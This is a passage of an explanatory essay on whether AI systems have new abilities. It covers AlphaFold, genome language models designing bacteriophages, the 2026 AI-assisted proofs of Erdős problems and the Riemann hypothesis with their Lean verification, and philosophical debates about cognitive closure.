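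It is also unclear how foreign these features are to people. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reported that people could often predict how a network would label strange pictures designed to fool it. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* repeated the work with tighter controls, and the agreement fell to near chance. But *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) found that subtle changes made to fool networks also affect people's judgements.

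This is better evidence of a new method than of a new ability. People recognise dogs and cats extremely well, but a network can reach the same answers partly through clues that people don't consciously use.

### Proteins and genomes

Nobody grows up learning to recognise patterns in proteins, as everyone does with faces and animals. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, which folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can easily read the order of the amino acids from a gene, but measuring the shape in a laboratory can take months or years. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape from the order. In 2020 it entered CASP, a contest in which teams predict shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. Its median score was about 92 out of 100, and the organisers considered scores above 90 roughly as good as a measurement.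 The other teams, who also had expert knowledge and powerful computers, were far behind.

No person can look at a list of several hundred amino acids and see the shape of the protein they form. But people have some talent for the problem when they get suitable tools. In 2011, players of Foldit, a computer game in which people twist a protein on the screen and receive a score, produced a model that helped scientists solve a structure they had worked on for more than a decade.

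AlphaFold's skill also rests on human work. It trained on more than 100,000 structures that laboratories had measured, and it compares each protein with its relatives in other species. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one tends to go with a mutation in the other, and biologists were already using this pattern with ordinary statistics. Scientists could therefore already measure the shapes of proteins and predict some of them. AlphaFold's new ability in 2020 was to predict most of them accurately.

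Genome language models learn from DNA as other language models learn from text. *A comprehensive survey of genome language models in bioinformatics* describes Evo, a model with 7 billion parameters that was trained on 2.7 million microbial genomes, one letter of DNA at a time. Biologists can recognise some short passages of DNA and use software to find genes, but they can't read a genome as they read a page. Evolution produced the DNA that Evo learned from, and people only collected it, so Evo's competence doesn't come from human writing.

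In *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model*, Merchant, King and colleagues (2025) gave the genomic language model Evo the DNA that normally surrounds genes with a certain function. Evo continued this DNA with new sequences that often had a related function, and laboratory tests confirmed that some of them worked.

Writing a complete genome is harder because all the parts have to work together. In *Transformer model generated bacteriophage genomes are compositionally distinct from natural sequences*, Ratcliff (2024) examined 1,002 genomes that an earlier model, megaDNA, generated for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Standard software classified only 58 per cent of them as viral, and a simple neural network could nearly always tell the generated genomes from natural genomes.

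In 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that Evo models had designed working bacteriophage genomes. They used a small, well-studied virus as a template and tested about 300 designs, of which 16 produced functioning viruses. *From prompts to genomes*, a later paper on such designs, describes the viruses as having "substantial evolutionary novelty". It also cautions that a fluent sequence may not function, and that biologists can learn less from comparing designs with known relatives as the designs become more unusual. Designs therefore still need to be tested in the laboratory.

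The working genomes are clearly new, but it is less certain that designing them is a new ability, since biologists can also make working viruses by changing a few letters of a natural one. Random changes as extensive as those in the more unusual designs would almost certainly destroy the virus, so the models must have learned some of the rules a genome has to follow to work. But the models had a template, people chose which designs to test, and about 95 per cent of the tested designs failed.

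### Statistics, perception and intelligence

Scientists used instruments and statistics to find patterns invisible to the eye long before neural networks existed, and these older methods can detect some of the signals that neural networks do. *An Investigation into Race Bias in Random Forest Models* applied a conventional statistical program to breast-scan measurements that people had defined in advance, and predicted race correctly 60 to 70 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. In *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques*, a neural network that learned directly from mammograms was right 86.7 per cent of the time. The two studies used different scans and patients, so the comparison is rough.

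In conventional statistics, a person decides what to measure, whereas a neural network works out its own measurements during training, including some that no scientist had thought of. Once scientists identify such a measurement, as Delavari and colleagues did with the blood vessels of the retina, they can use it without the network. The network would keep its advantage only if its measurements were too numerous or too complicated for people to adopt.

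A network can pick up information it was not trained to find. Banerjee and colleagues took an X-ray network trained only to detect disease, froze it, and trained a new final layer to predict race from its internal representations. The AUC for Black patients was 0.86, so the network had picked up information about race. People still choose the question, however, and here a person had to ask whether the information was there. *Unbiased identification of novel subclinical imaging biomarkers using unsupervised deep learning* argues that networks trained on labelled examples can find only what experts have defined in advance, which is not quite true of this network.

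A sceptic could accept all this and still deny that it shows intelligence, since a metal detector also responds to things people can't perceive and nobody thinks it is intelligent. But a metal detector does only what its designers built it to do, whereas these networks learned from examples. Radiologists also learn to recognise tumours largely from examples, and people readily accept that their skill involves intelligence. Chollet's definition gives a better reason for doubt, because the networks needed up to 1.8 million photographs, while ophthalmologists learned several of the cues from a training course. That comparison is unfair, however, because the networks had to discover the cues without a teacher.

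## The mathematical discoveries of 2026 and whether their ideas were new

Doctors had no reason to look for a patient's sex in a photograph of the retina, so their failure to see it was weak evidence of a human limit. Mathematicians, however, had tried hard to solve the problems in this section, some for decades and one for more than 150 years. When a machine proves something they could not, the result is new, but people dispute whether the ideas in the proof are also new.

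### Boden's three kinds of creativity

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, best known for her book *The Creative Mind* (1990), distinguished three ways of arriving at new ideas:

- **Combinational** creativity joins familiar ideas that nobody had joined before.
- **Exploratory** creativity stays within an accepted set of rules and finds something that others had overlooked, such as a strong new opening in chess.
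- **Transformational** creativity changes the rules, which allows ideas that the old rules excluded. Negative numbers are an example. As Hindustan Times points out, no calculator could subtract three from two before people had that concept.

In one sense every proof is exploratory, because it draws out the consequences of axioms that mathematicians already accept. But mathematicians also invent concepts, usually by writing new definitions, and a good concept lets them ask and answer questions they could not state before. They call this theory-building. A proof that contained such a concept would be the mathematical equivalent of a transformation.

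All three kinds describe what people do. A machine that transformed a field would refute the claim that machines can only recombine human ideas. It would not by itself show a form of intelligence that people lack, because mathematicians have also transformed their field.

### Erdős problem 1196

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left so many open problems that mathematicians keep a numbered list of them. Problem 1196 concerns sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another, such as 6, 10 and 15. Each number a in a set contributes 1/(a × log a) to a total, where log is the natural logarithm. Erdős and two colleagues asked whether the total can be noticeably more than 1 when all the numbers in the set are very large. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-5.4 Pro found a proof that it can't.

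According to the mathematician Terence Tao, the people who had worked on the problem had all made the same wrong first move. If he is right, the proof was exploratory and resembles AlphaGo's move 37, because in both cases a shared habit had kept experts from a good option. The model avoided this habit even though it had learned from such experts' writing. That is an achievement, but a person who started differently might also have found the proof.

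### The unit distance problem

Given n points on a flat surface, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? In a square grid with neighbouring points one unit apart, a point well inside the grid is one unit from four others. If the grid shrinks until five steps make one unit, the same point is one unit from 12 others, because going three steps across and four up also covers a distance of five steps. The number of pairs roughly triples. Finding the best scale means finding numbers that are the sum of two squares in many ways, and with good choices the number of pairs grows slightly faster than n.

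In 1946 Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better. For any ε > 0, he expected the number of pairs to stay below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample, which means that for some fixed δ > 0, the number of pairs can exceed n^(1+δ) for infinitely many n.

In ScienceAlert, the mathematician Melissa Lee describes this as the first major open problem that AI solved with minimal human help beyond the initial prompt. The model was general-purpose, and OpenAI published the prompt and an account of the model's chain of thought. Several leading mathematicians commented on the paper. Within days, Will Sawin had followed the same reasoning to a stronger result, which suggests that people could understand and use it. Even his version reportedly beats the grid only when the number of points reaches about 1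 followed by two million zeros, so nobody could have discovered the improvement by drawing arrangements or testing them on a computer.

Daniel Litt called the counterexample "the first result produced autonomously by an AI that I find interesting in itself". Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, said he would have recommended it to a leading journal "without any hesitation". He also considered how many hints an expert would have needed to find the same proof. Many of the ideas were already in the literature, and for those an expert would have needed no hint, or only a general suggestion to look something up. Lee concludes that an expert could probably have found the proof with a few hints.

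This makes the counterexample a strong case of combinational creativity. It uses algebraic number theory, which studies number systems that extend the whole numbers, to solve a problem in geometry. That connection already partly existed, since finding the best scale for a grid takes some number theory. But the hint test understates the achievement, because only someone who already knows the proof can choose the right hints.

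### What a Lean check establishes

Mathematicians could read the unit distance paper for themselves. Most of the later proofs were much harder to read, so confidence in them rests largely on Lean. A theorem in Lean has two parts, as in this very short example:

```
theorem swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b
```

The part before `:=` is the statement that adding two whole numbers in either order gives the same answer. The part after is the proof, which here just cites a fact from Lean's library. A small program called the kernel checks that the proof follows from basic axioms. A person who trusts the kernel has to read only the statement and the definitions it uses, however long the proof is.

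Microsoft developed Lean in the early 2010s to check that software works as intended, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, and mathematicians later adopted it. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) recounts that in 2021 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked Lean's users to validate a complicated new proof. A person already had that argument and wanted to confirm it. In 2026, AI companies began to release proofs in Lean that no person had yet understood.

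A successful check shows that the statement is true, assuming that the kernel has no bug and the statement means what people think it means. It can't show whether the ideas are new or whether a paper published alongside the code describes the same proof.

### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of fluids such as water and air. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth must stay smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite at some point. This question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving each one.

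On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) describes how the announcement started a debate over how to divide the credit between people and the machine. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on a rival proof, and Understanding AI reports allegations that OpenAI bullied them. They announced a stronger solution of their own on 20 November.

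OpenAI's solution came with a paper and Lean code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the two and found they did not match. Hansen thinks that the code solves the problem but that the paper contains something different. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the Lean check supports only the proof in the code, and mathematicians who study the paper may be studying an argument no computer has verified.

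Buckmaster called the announcement "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". The comparison fits the shock mathematicians felt but is not evidence of new ideas, because Deep Blue won largely through fast search. Mathematicians have been trying to understand the solution since September, and it is too early to say whether its ideas were new.

### The October release and the quasi-Riemann hypothesis

In October, OpenAI published hundreds of results from an internal model at once. CNA's *From solving to 'digesting'* (2026) reports 722 research papers, while Understanding AI reports 706 significant results. The figures may differ because one counts papers and the other counts significant results, but neither report includes its counting method.

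The mathematician David Manderscheid writes in CNA that OpenAI has already retracted some of the papers because of mistakes, and that a human mathematician could not understand most of the others. In *oai-math-revised*, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) invited mathematicians to help rewrite the papers, partly because their citations can be incomplete. An idea can look original when the paper does not cite its source.

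The most celebrated result in the release was the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which is about the distribution of prime numbers. A formula estimates how many primes lie below a given number. For a million, the formula gives about 78,627, and the actual count is 78,498 (Datta, 2026, *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*). Mathematicians wanted to know how large the error can become for larger numbers.

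The answer depends on the Riemann zeta function, which starts from the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

The variable s is a complex number, which has a real part and an imaginary part. Mathematicians extend the function to values of s for which the sum would grow without limit. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points, called the nontrivial zeros. Each nontrivial zero adds a wave to the error in the prime count, and the wave grows faster the larger the zero's real part is. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the nontrivial zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. *The Riemann Hypothesis and Prime Numbers* (2026) mentions a database of more than 103 billion nontrivial zeros that all have this real part, but a list of examples can't rule out an exception among the rest.

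The quasi-Riemann hypothesis makes the weaker claim that the real parts of the zeros stay below some fixed number smaller than 1. Nobody had proved this for any such number. *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a later preprint, cites two papers by OpenAI, one of which shows that no zero has a real part above 7/8. The preprint gives another proof, but it rules out only zeros with real parts above 599/600, a much weaker bound. The Riemann hypothesis limits the error in estimating the number of primes up to 10²⁴ to roughly a trillion, ignoring smaller factors. The 7/8 result allows an error a billion times as large.

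OpenAI released a 199-page explanation written by AI. Experts have since worked through the proof, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) contrasts it in this respect with other recent AI proofs. Jonathan Keating's judgement that it assembled ideas people had already toyed with is therefore based on more than a first look. He added that people may have lacked "the courage or the foresight or the mental capacity" to put them together. Another person might have had the courage or foresight, but if the obstacle was mental capacity, the model may have combined more ideas than one person can manage, which would be better evidence of a new ability.

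On 26 October OpenAI announced three further results. According to *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, they include a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension and a disproof of a widely held assumption about how fast algorithms can solve certain problems. The third concerns another Millennium problem, on the mathematical foundations of particle physics. OpenAI has withheld that 1,147-page proof while five physicists examine it, so outsiders can't judge whether it is correct or original.

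### How Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge and Claude had already made progress on Riemann's problem. In August, Alpöge and Ralph Furman published a proof that more than two thirds of the zeta function's zeros lie on the line where the real part is 1/2. The proof still allowed for infinitely many exceptions. *Nontrivial Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function and Its Derivative* (2026) cites Anthropic's announcement that Claude had improved on the previous bound.

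The work on the full proof lasted from 6 October to 16 November. In a four-page note released on 20 November, Alpöge describes a long collaboration in which he chose the direction. He had noticed that two quite different ideas worked together in a simplified setting to give a very simple proof of a famous relative of the Riemann hypothesis. He then steered Claude towards a similar situation for the whole numbers. He writes that Claude "far outpaced" him from there.

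The argument descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov used to prove a version of the Riemann hypothesis for polynomials. Stepanov's method limits how many solutions an equation can have:

1. Construct a polynomial that equals zero at every solution, and make it vanish there many times over. For example, (x − 3)² vanishes twice at x = 3.
2. Use the fact that a polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats.
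3. Divide. If the polynomial vanishes ten times at each solution, there can be at most 100 solutions.

The number of times a zero repeats is called its multiplicity, and mathematicians find it by differentiating the polynomial. Whole numbers can't be differentiated, so the method had no obvious counterpart for them. Alpöge recognised one of OpenAI's October arguments as Stepanov's method without multiplicity, so the missing piece was a substitute for repeated zeros.

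The substitute came from theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetrical function into another with different symmetries. Alpöge and Claude had begun to consider applying several lifts in a row, each imitating an extra repeat. For a sum over primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, or 1,000 lifts for primes up to a million. Alpöge predicts that this will make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs" and counts it among tens of contributions that amazed him.

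Root.cz's Czech report *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes the resulting tension between high divisibility and limited size. For example, a whole number that is divisible by 2 twenty times over is either zero or at least 1,048,576 in size, so a proof that it is smaller than a million also proves that it is zero.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the rest of the argument into three stages. The first uses theta lifts and other tools to show that a certain sum over primes stays below a ceiling over long stretches of the number line. The second shows that a zero with a real part above 1/2 would push the sum above that ceiling at some point, so no such zero exists. The third uses the symmetry of the zeros about the line at 1/2. An exception on the left would have a mirror image on the right, which the second stage has already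 ruled out.

The account of who did what comes almost entirely from Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) notes that he announced the proof in the week of Anthropic's stock market flotation. He denies that the timing was cynical. Some details support his account, such as his admission that he has little mastery of an area of mathematics on which the proof relies heavily. But Claude compiled the note's timeline, and Alpöge says his descriptions of the parts he understands least paraphrase an AI summary and may make no sense.

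The Off the Kuff blog post *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes a news report in which the mathematician Steven Strogatz compares Alpöge and Claude to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". The comparison seems fair. Alpöge could not have reached the result alone, but nobody knows whether Claude would have found the approach without him.

### Checking the proof

Alpöge released the proof only as Lean code, in 175,187 files with about 17 million lines. By the next day, volunteers had checked it. In the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities wrote that they had "full confidence" in the proof. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.) They had checked four things:

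1. **The statement is right.** It was already part of Mathlib, and experts had examined it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had reported a formal statement of the hypothesis more than a year earlier, so Alpöge could not have adjusted the wording to make it easier to prove.
2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people ran it and obtained the same output.
3. **The code proves that statement.** Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's.
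4. **The proof is valid.** Lean's kernel accepted it, as did several checkers that other people had written in different programming languages. Two of the checkers come with their own proofs that they can't accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound.

Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated much of this work and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all the files compiled and that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second kernel checked nearly 1.5 million definitions and intermediate results and found no errors. The proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis for a wider family of functions, which Keating considers "vastly more important".

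Alpöge's code was far longer than it needed to be, and he conceded that it was "full of garbage". On 25 November Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, released a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, along with a more readable version of about 300,000. Rubinstein checked the shorter version and found no errors in it either.

Many reports said that a written version of the proof filled 250,000 pages. Hindustan Times described a document of roughly that length that Alpöge had chosen not to release, while CNA said the solution itself was that long. The number came from a footnote in Alpöge's note. Business Standard reports that he later called it a joke and apologised for the confusion.

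People have started to write explanations. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page draft guide with the help of three AI systems. It deduces the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and some supporting estimates, but that inequality depends on thirteen hypotheses that the guide does not prove. Root.cz mentions two longer reconstructions, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, which also relied heavily on AI and which no independent person has fully reviewed.

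On 2 December the Berkeley mathematician Olga Holtz published a much shorter derivation, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (2026). She samples a sum over primes only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on. She shows that the Riemann hypothesis follows if the average of these samples stays below a certain limit, because a zero off the critical line would leave a detectable trace in them. She doesn't prove this bound, which is the hardest part and for now depends on the Lean proof. According to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026), the note is six pages long and Holtz wrote it with help from ChatGPT.

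The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award Alpöge its prize. International Business Times quotes the institute's president, Martin Bridson, as saying that the prize rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era". The rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians. A delay is therefore little evidence that the institute doubts the proof, and Bridson described the announcement as "of historic significance".

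### Masullo's draft

Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, had been working on the Riemann hypothesis without AI for almost 12 years. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil made public Masullo's attempt, an unfinished draft of more than 900 pages. Masullo said it was "in no way in a state that is fit for submission or dissemination".

Brian Conrad, also of Stanford, considers the draft credible and without major gaps, according to the news report in Off the Kuff. He says its approach is completely different from Alpöge and Claude's. Conrad supervised Masullo's doctoral thesis, so his opinion is informed but not fully independent. He also called it "frankly completely outrageous" that Alpöge had released a proof he did not fully understand.

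If Masullo's proof is correct, a person working largely alone will have proved the Riemann hypothesis at about the same time as the machine. Proving it would then have been within human ability, although the machine might still have used an approach that no person would have taken. If the proof is wrong, that won't show that the problem was beyond human ability, because someone else might have solved it later.

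### Were the ideas in the Riemann proof new?

In a March interview, Tao said that the Riemann hypothesis would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between previously unconnected areas. In Boden's terms, the first would be transformational and the second combinational. According to the newsletter thezvi, he still thought in October that the problem needed something beyond current AI, and he suggested 2050 as a possible date for a proof. He was wrong about the date, but either of his two routes could still turn out to be right.

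Keating's impression is that the proof uses "completely different ingredients", which would suggest at least a new connection. But ingredients that are new to work on the Riemann hypothesis may be familiar elsewhere. Theta lifts, Stepanov's method and many of the other tools in the argument existed long before Claude. Rubinstein has compiled a list of the published results that the Lean code uses. James Maynard, another Fields medallist at Oxford, thinks it is "too early to say" how much of the proof is theory-building and how much relies on existing techniques.

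The chain of √X theta lifts is the strongest candidate for something more. One could call it exploratory, since it repeats a known operation far more times than people had thought to. It could also turn out to be the start of a new theory, in which long chains do for whole numbers what differentiation does for polynomials. Which description fits better depends partly on whether simplified versions of the proof still need the chain. Alpöge expects short arguments to follow quickly and admits that he may have built many strange choices into this one.

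Another sign of a new concept would be that it solves other problems. On 29 November, Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to further families of zeta functions. Its Lean code compiles but relies on three assumptions taken from published theorems. Root.cz reports that reviewers must still confirm that the assumptions match those theorems. Even if the extension succeeds, applying the method to such closely related functions would be weaker evidence of a new concept than applying it in a distant field.

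Mathematicians often need years to find what Tao calls a result's "right proof rather than its first proof" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). Until they do, they can't easily separate the central idea from the material around it.

### What the discoveries show so far

| Discovery | Is the result new? | Are the ideas new? |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős problem 1196 | Yes | A step within existing mathematics that people had overlooked |
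| Unit distance counterexample | Yes | A new combination of mostly known ideas |
| Navier–Stokes | Yes, if the Lean code is right | Not yet known |
| Quasi-Riemann hypothesis | Yes | A new combination of familiar ideas |
| Other October papers | Many appear to be, but OpenAI has retracted some | Not yet known for most |
| Riemann hypothesis | Yes | At least a new combination; whether it contains a new concept is not yet known |

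Nobody has yet shown that any of these proofs contains a new concept. But if a human had written the unit distance paper, they would have earned a great deal of credit for originality.

The case for a new ability is stronger. No individual mathematician has solved open problems across so many fields in a few months. It is harder to say whether mathematicians working together could have done so. They had the relevant literature, strong incentives and plenty of time, and they had failed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years. But people regularly solve problems that earlier generations could not, so a long failure doesn't prove that they would never have succeeded.

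AI companies may also publicise the famous problems that suit their models and say less about the rest. The Riemann hypothesis is a good answer to this concern, as Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out, because people had named it in advance as a test. But a mathematician guided that proof, so it is evidence of what a person and a machine can do together. The unit distance counterexample is a smaller result but better evidence of what a machine can do alone.

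People also chose nearly all of these problems. Manderscheid gives the example of compressed sensing, the mathematics that allows modern MRI machines to build an image from far fewer scans. Inventing it required both new mathematics and the right questions, and he believes current models would not have produced those questions. The proofs of 2026 can't show whether he is right, because they solve problems that mathematicians had already posed.

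## Whether there is thinking that people could never follow

After the Riemann proof passed its computer checks, the mathematician Daniel Litt called it "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said that no human understood it yet, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*. People may come to understand it as they study it. A machine's thinking would be new in the strongest sense only if people could not follow it however much time and memory they had. Philosophers disagree about whether such thinking is possible.

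### Pencil, paper and unlimited time

The main argument that people could follow any kind of thinking begins with Turing's 1936 analysis of what a person does when calculating by fixed rules. The person looks at a symbol, keeps track of the current stage of the procedure, writes or erases something and moves on. Turing argued that every calculation by rule consists of steps like these, so a person with pencil, paper and enough time can carry out any computation that a machine can.

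A person could run a language model by hand. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token performs roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions to produce it. At ten seconds per operation, a person working without sleep would need about 63,000 years to produce one token.

The physicist David Deutsch goes further in *David Deutsch*, an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argues that only speed and memory limit what a human brain can compute, and that people can extend both with the same technology that makes machines fast. If a machine had a special circuit for a concept that people lack, he says, the circuit could only be another computer, which receives some signals and sends out others. He says engineers could in principle give a person the same concept by connecting their brain to a device that computes the same signals.

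Deutsch also calls people "universal explainers", meaning that they can understand anything that can be explained. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion, quotes his reply to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality might be beyond our brains just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch writes that if the obstacle is speed or memory, computers can remove it, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If it is anything else, he thinks Rees's suggestion amounts to claiming that the world can't be explained, which he compares to believing in the supernatural.

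This last step is not justified. Rees suggested only that *people* might be unable to explain something, which leaves open that another kind of mind could.

### Carrying out steps and understanding them

A person can follow every step of a procedure without understanding the result. One commenter in the discussion gives the example of the Ackermann function, which is defined in three short lines but grows extremely fast. Its value for the inputs 4 and 2 already has 19,729 digits. The commenter says that with unlimited paper and time they could compute the value for 5 and 5, but would have no idea what to make of it.

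Another commenter mentions the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, and still knows no Chinese afterwards. Searle was arguing that computers don't understand language, but the example also applies to a person who imitates a computer. Someone who ran Claude by hand could write out a proof of the Riemann hypothesis without understanding any of it. Turing's argument therefore shows that people can reproduce whatever a machine produces, but not that they can understand it.

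A defender of Deutsch points out that he never equated the two, which is why he argues separately about explanations. The claim that people can explain everything then needs its own support. The best evidence is that people have come to understand relativity and genetics, which their ancestors never needed to survive, but this record can't include anything people are unable to think of.

Adding hardware to the brain doesn't settle the question either. One commenter accepts that a future self with a gradually extended brain might understand anything, but doubts that it could explain what it understood to the present self. If people can follow a machine's thinking only after engineers install the machine's circuits in their brains, the machine had something that people lacked.

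It can be unclear who understands a theory, even among people who use it successfully. In Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*, the science journalist John Horgan says physicists accept quantum mechanics because it predicts the results of experiments so well, not because it makes sense to them. Deutsch says it makes perfect sense if every possible outcome happens in some universe, a view many physicists reject.

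### Cognitive closure

The philosopher Colin McGinn gave the opposing view its standard form in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989). He calls a type of mind **cognitively closed** to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can't lead to an understanding of that theory. Monkeys' minds are closed to the theory of electrons, though electrons are real. Human minds are also products of evolution, so McGinn sees no reason to expect them to be able to understand everything.

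His main example is consciousness. He is sure that some natural property of the brain explains it, but he thinks people can never find out what that property is. Introspection shows people their experiences but not how those experiences depend on the brain, and observing the brain shows only more physical facts. He admits that the long history of failure to explain consciousness suggests this but does not prove it.

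McGinn credits the linguist Noam Chomsky with a related distinction between **problems**, which human minds are equipped to solve, and **mysteries**, which they are not. Chomsky's favourite illustration is gravity. Under Newton's law, bodies attract each other across empty space, an idea Newton found absurd. On chomsky.info, Chomsky writes that Newton looked for a way round this for the rest of his life. Physicists have since largely stopped asking for a mechanism they can picture and accepted theories they can use.

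In *The Brain and its Boundaries* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett rejected the comparison with animals. A monkey can't understand the theory of electrons, but it can't understand the question either: "The monkey isn't baffled, not even a little bit." People do understand the question of how the brain produces consciousness. Dennett therefore asked McGinn for an example of a creature that understands a question but could never understand the answer. McGinn had mentioned young children, who don't fit because they grow up.

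Dennett's reply works well for the mathematics of 2026, because people posed nearly all the problems that the machines solved. It gives no assurance about questions that people can't ask. If a machine raised such a question, people might mistake it for nonsense.

Dennett also argued that people have always thought with tools. He says the human brain could not even grasp long division without pencil and paper. In *The end of science?*, Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) develop this reply by describing tools that extend the mind and that people can combine in an unlimited number of ways. They conclude that anyone who calls something a permanent mystery should show that no possible combination of tools would help.

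Nobody could ever show that some thinking is beyond every combination of people and tools, or that some combination will always be enough. The argument that people could follow any thinking with the right tools also becomes circular when the tool is an AI system. If the machine does the understanding and the person only reads its answer, the tool hasn't extended the person's mind as pencil and paper do.

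Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, find a gap in McGinn's reasoning. They distinguish between having a true theory and feeling that one grasps it. They argue that McGinn shows at most that people could never make intuitive sense of the true theory of consciousness, and that people might still write that theory down and test it. Newton's law is arguably an example of a theory people have without grasping it intuitively. The Riemann proof was another example when Alpöge released it, since people had the proof and knew it was valid before anyone grasped it.

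This is a good defence of human science, which can go on producing true theories even if nobody finds them intuitive. But it is weaker support for the view that people could follow any thinking a machine could do. If people had many true theories that only machines could grasp, the machines would have an ability that people lacked.

### The physical limits of the brain

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives a more concrete reason to think that machines could go beyond people. He lists physical limits on the brain that don't apply to computers:

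| | Human brain | Computers |
|---|---|---|
| Signals or cycles per second | A few hundred at most | About 2 billion |
| Speed at which signals travel | A few hundred metres per second | Up to 300 million metres per second |
| Size | Has to fit inside the skull | Can fill a warehouse |

The brain runs on about 20 watts, gets tired within hours and declines over decades. Programs are far easier to copy and edit than brains. Carlsmith concludes that human abilities are nowhere near any hard limit and that some possible systems could reason much better than people.

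These figures don't mean that a computer thinks ten million times as fast as a person. The brain has at least 100 trillion connections between its cells, and huge numbers of them work at once, while a computer chip does comparatively little in one cycle. Deutsch could accept everything in the table, because these are limits on speed and memory.

Writing lets people store a proof of any length, but they can still keep only a few ideas in mind at once. If understanding the proof means seeing how a thousand facts fit together, looking them up one at a time may never be enough, even with unlimited time.

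By packaging ideas, people have followed arguments far too long to hold in mind all at once. Once mathematicians have proved a theorem, they can use it as a single step and forget the hundreds of steps behind it. A good definition likewise lets them treat a complicated set of conditions as one idea. Vlerick (2014), in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, denies that the brain's limits alone put any truth beyond us. Whether he is right about proofs depends on whether people can always find suitable theorems and definitions.

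### How long 17 million lines would take to read

The Riemann proof shows how much difference packaging can make. Suppose a mathematician reads Lean code at ten seconds a line and works 2,000 hours a year. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) gives the lengths of the three versions:

| Version | Lines | Hours needed | Working years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17,000,000 | About 47,000 | About 24 |
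| Rewritten to be readable | 300,000 | About 830 | About 0.4 |
| Rewritten to be short | 76,000 | About 210 | About 0.1 |

In November 2026, Alpöge's version would have taken most of a career to read. Five days later, there was a version that a person could read in little more than five weeks. Human ability had not changed in those five days, so the difference in reading time is not evidence of what people can understand in principle.

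A proof can be too long for a person to follow in practice, but length alone never makes it impossible to follow in principle, because every proof is finite. If a proof would take one mathematician about 25 years to read, a hundred could divide it among themselves and finish in about three months, though each would know only a hundredth of it.

A reader can check a simple step in ten seconds but can rarely see in that time why someone took it. After finishing all 17 million lines, the reader might be sure that the proof was valid but unable to explain why it worked. A shorter proof is valuable mainly because its important steps are easier to find.

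The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is a more extreme case. Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann feita por IA?* reports that within weeks the mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł reduced the argument in OpenAI's 49-page paper to half a page. Only experts can follow such a summary, because it relies on theory they spent years learning.

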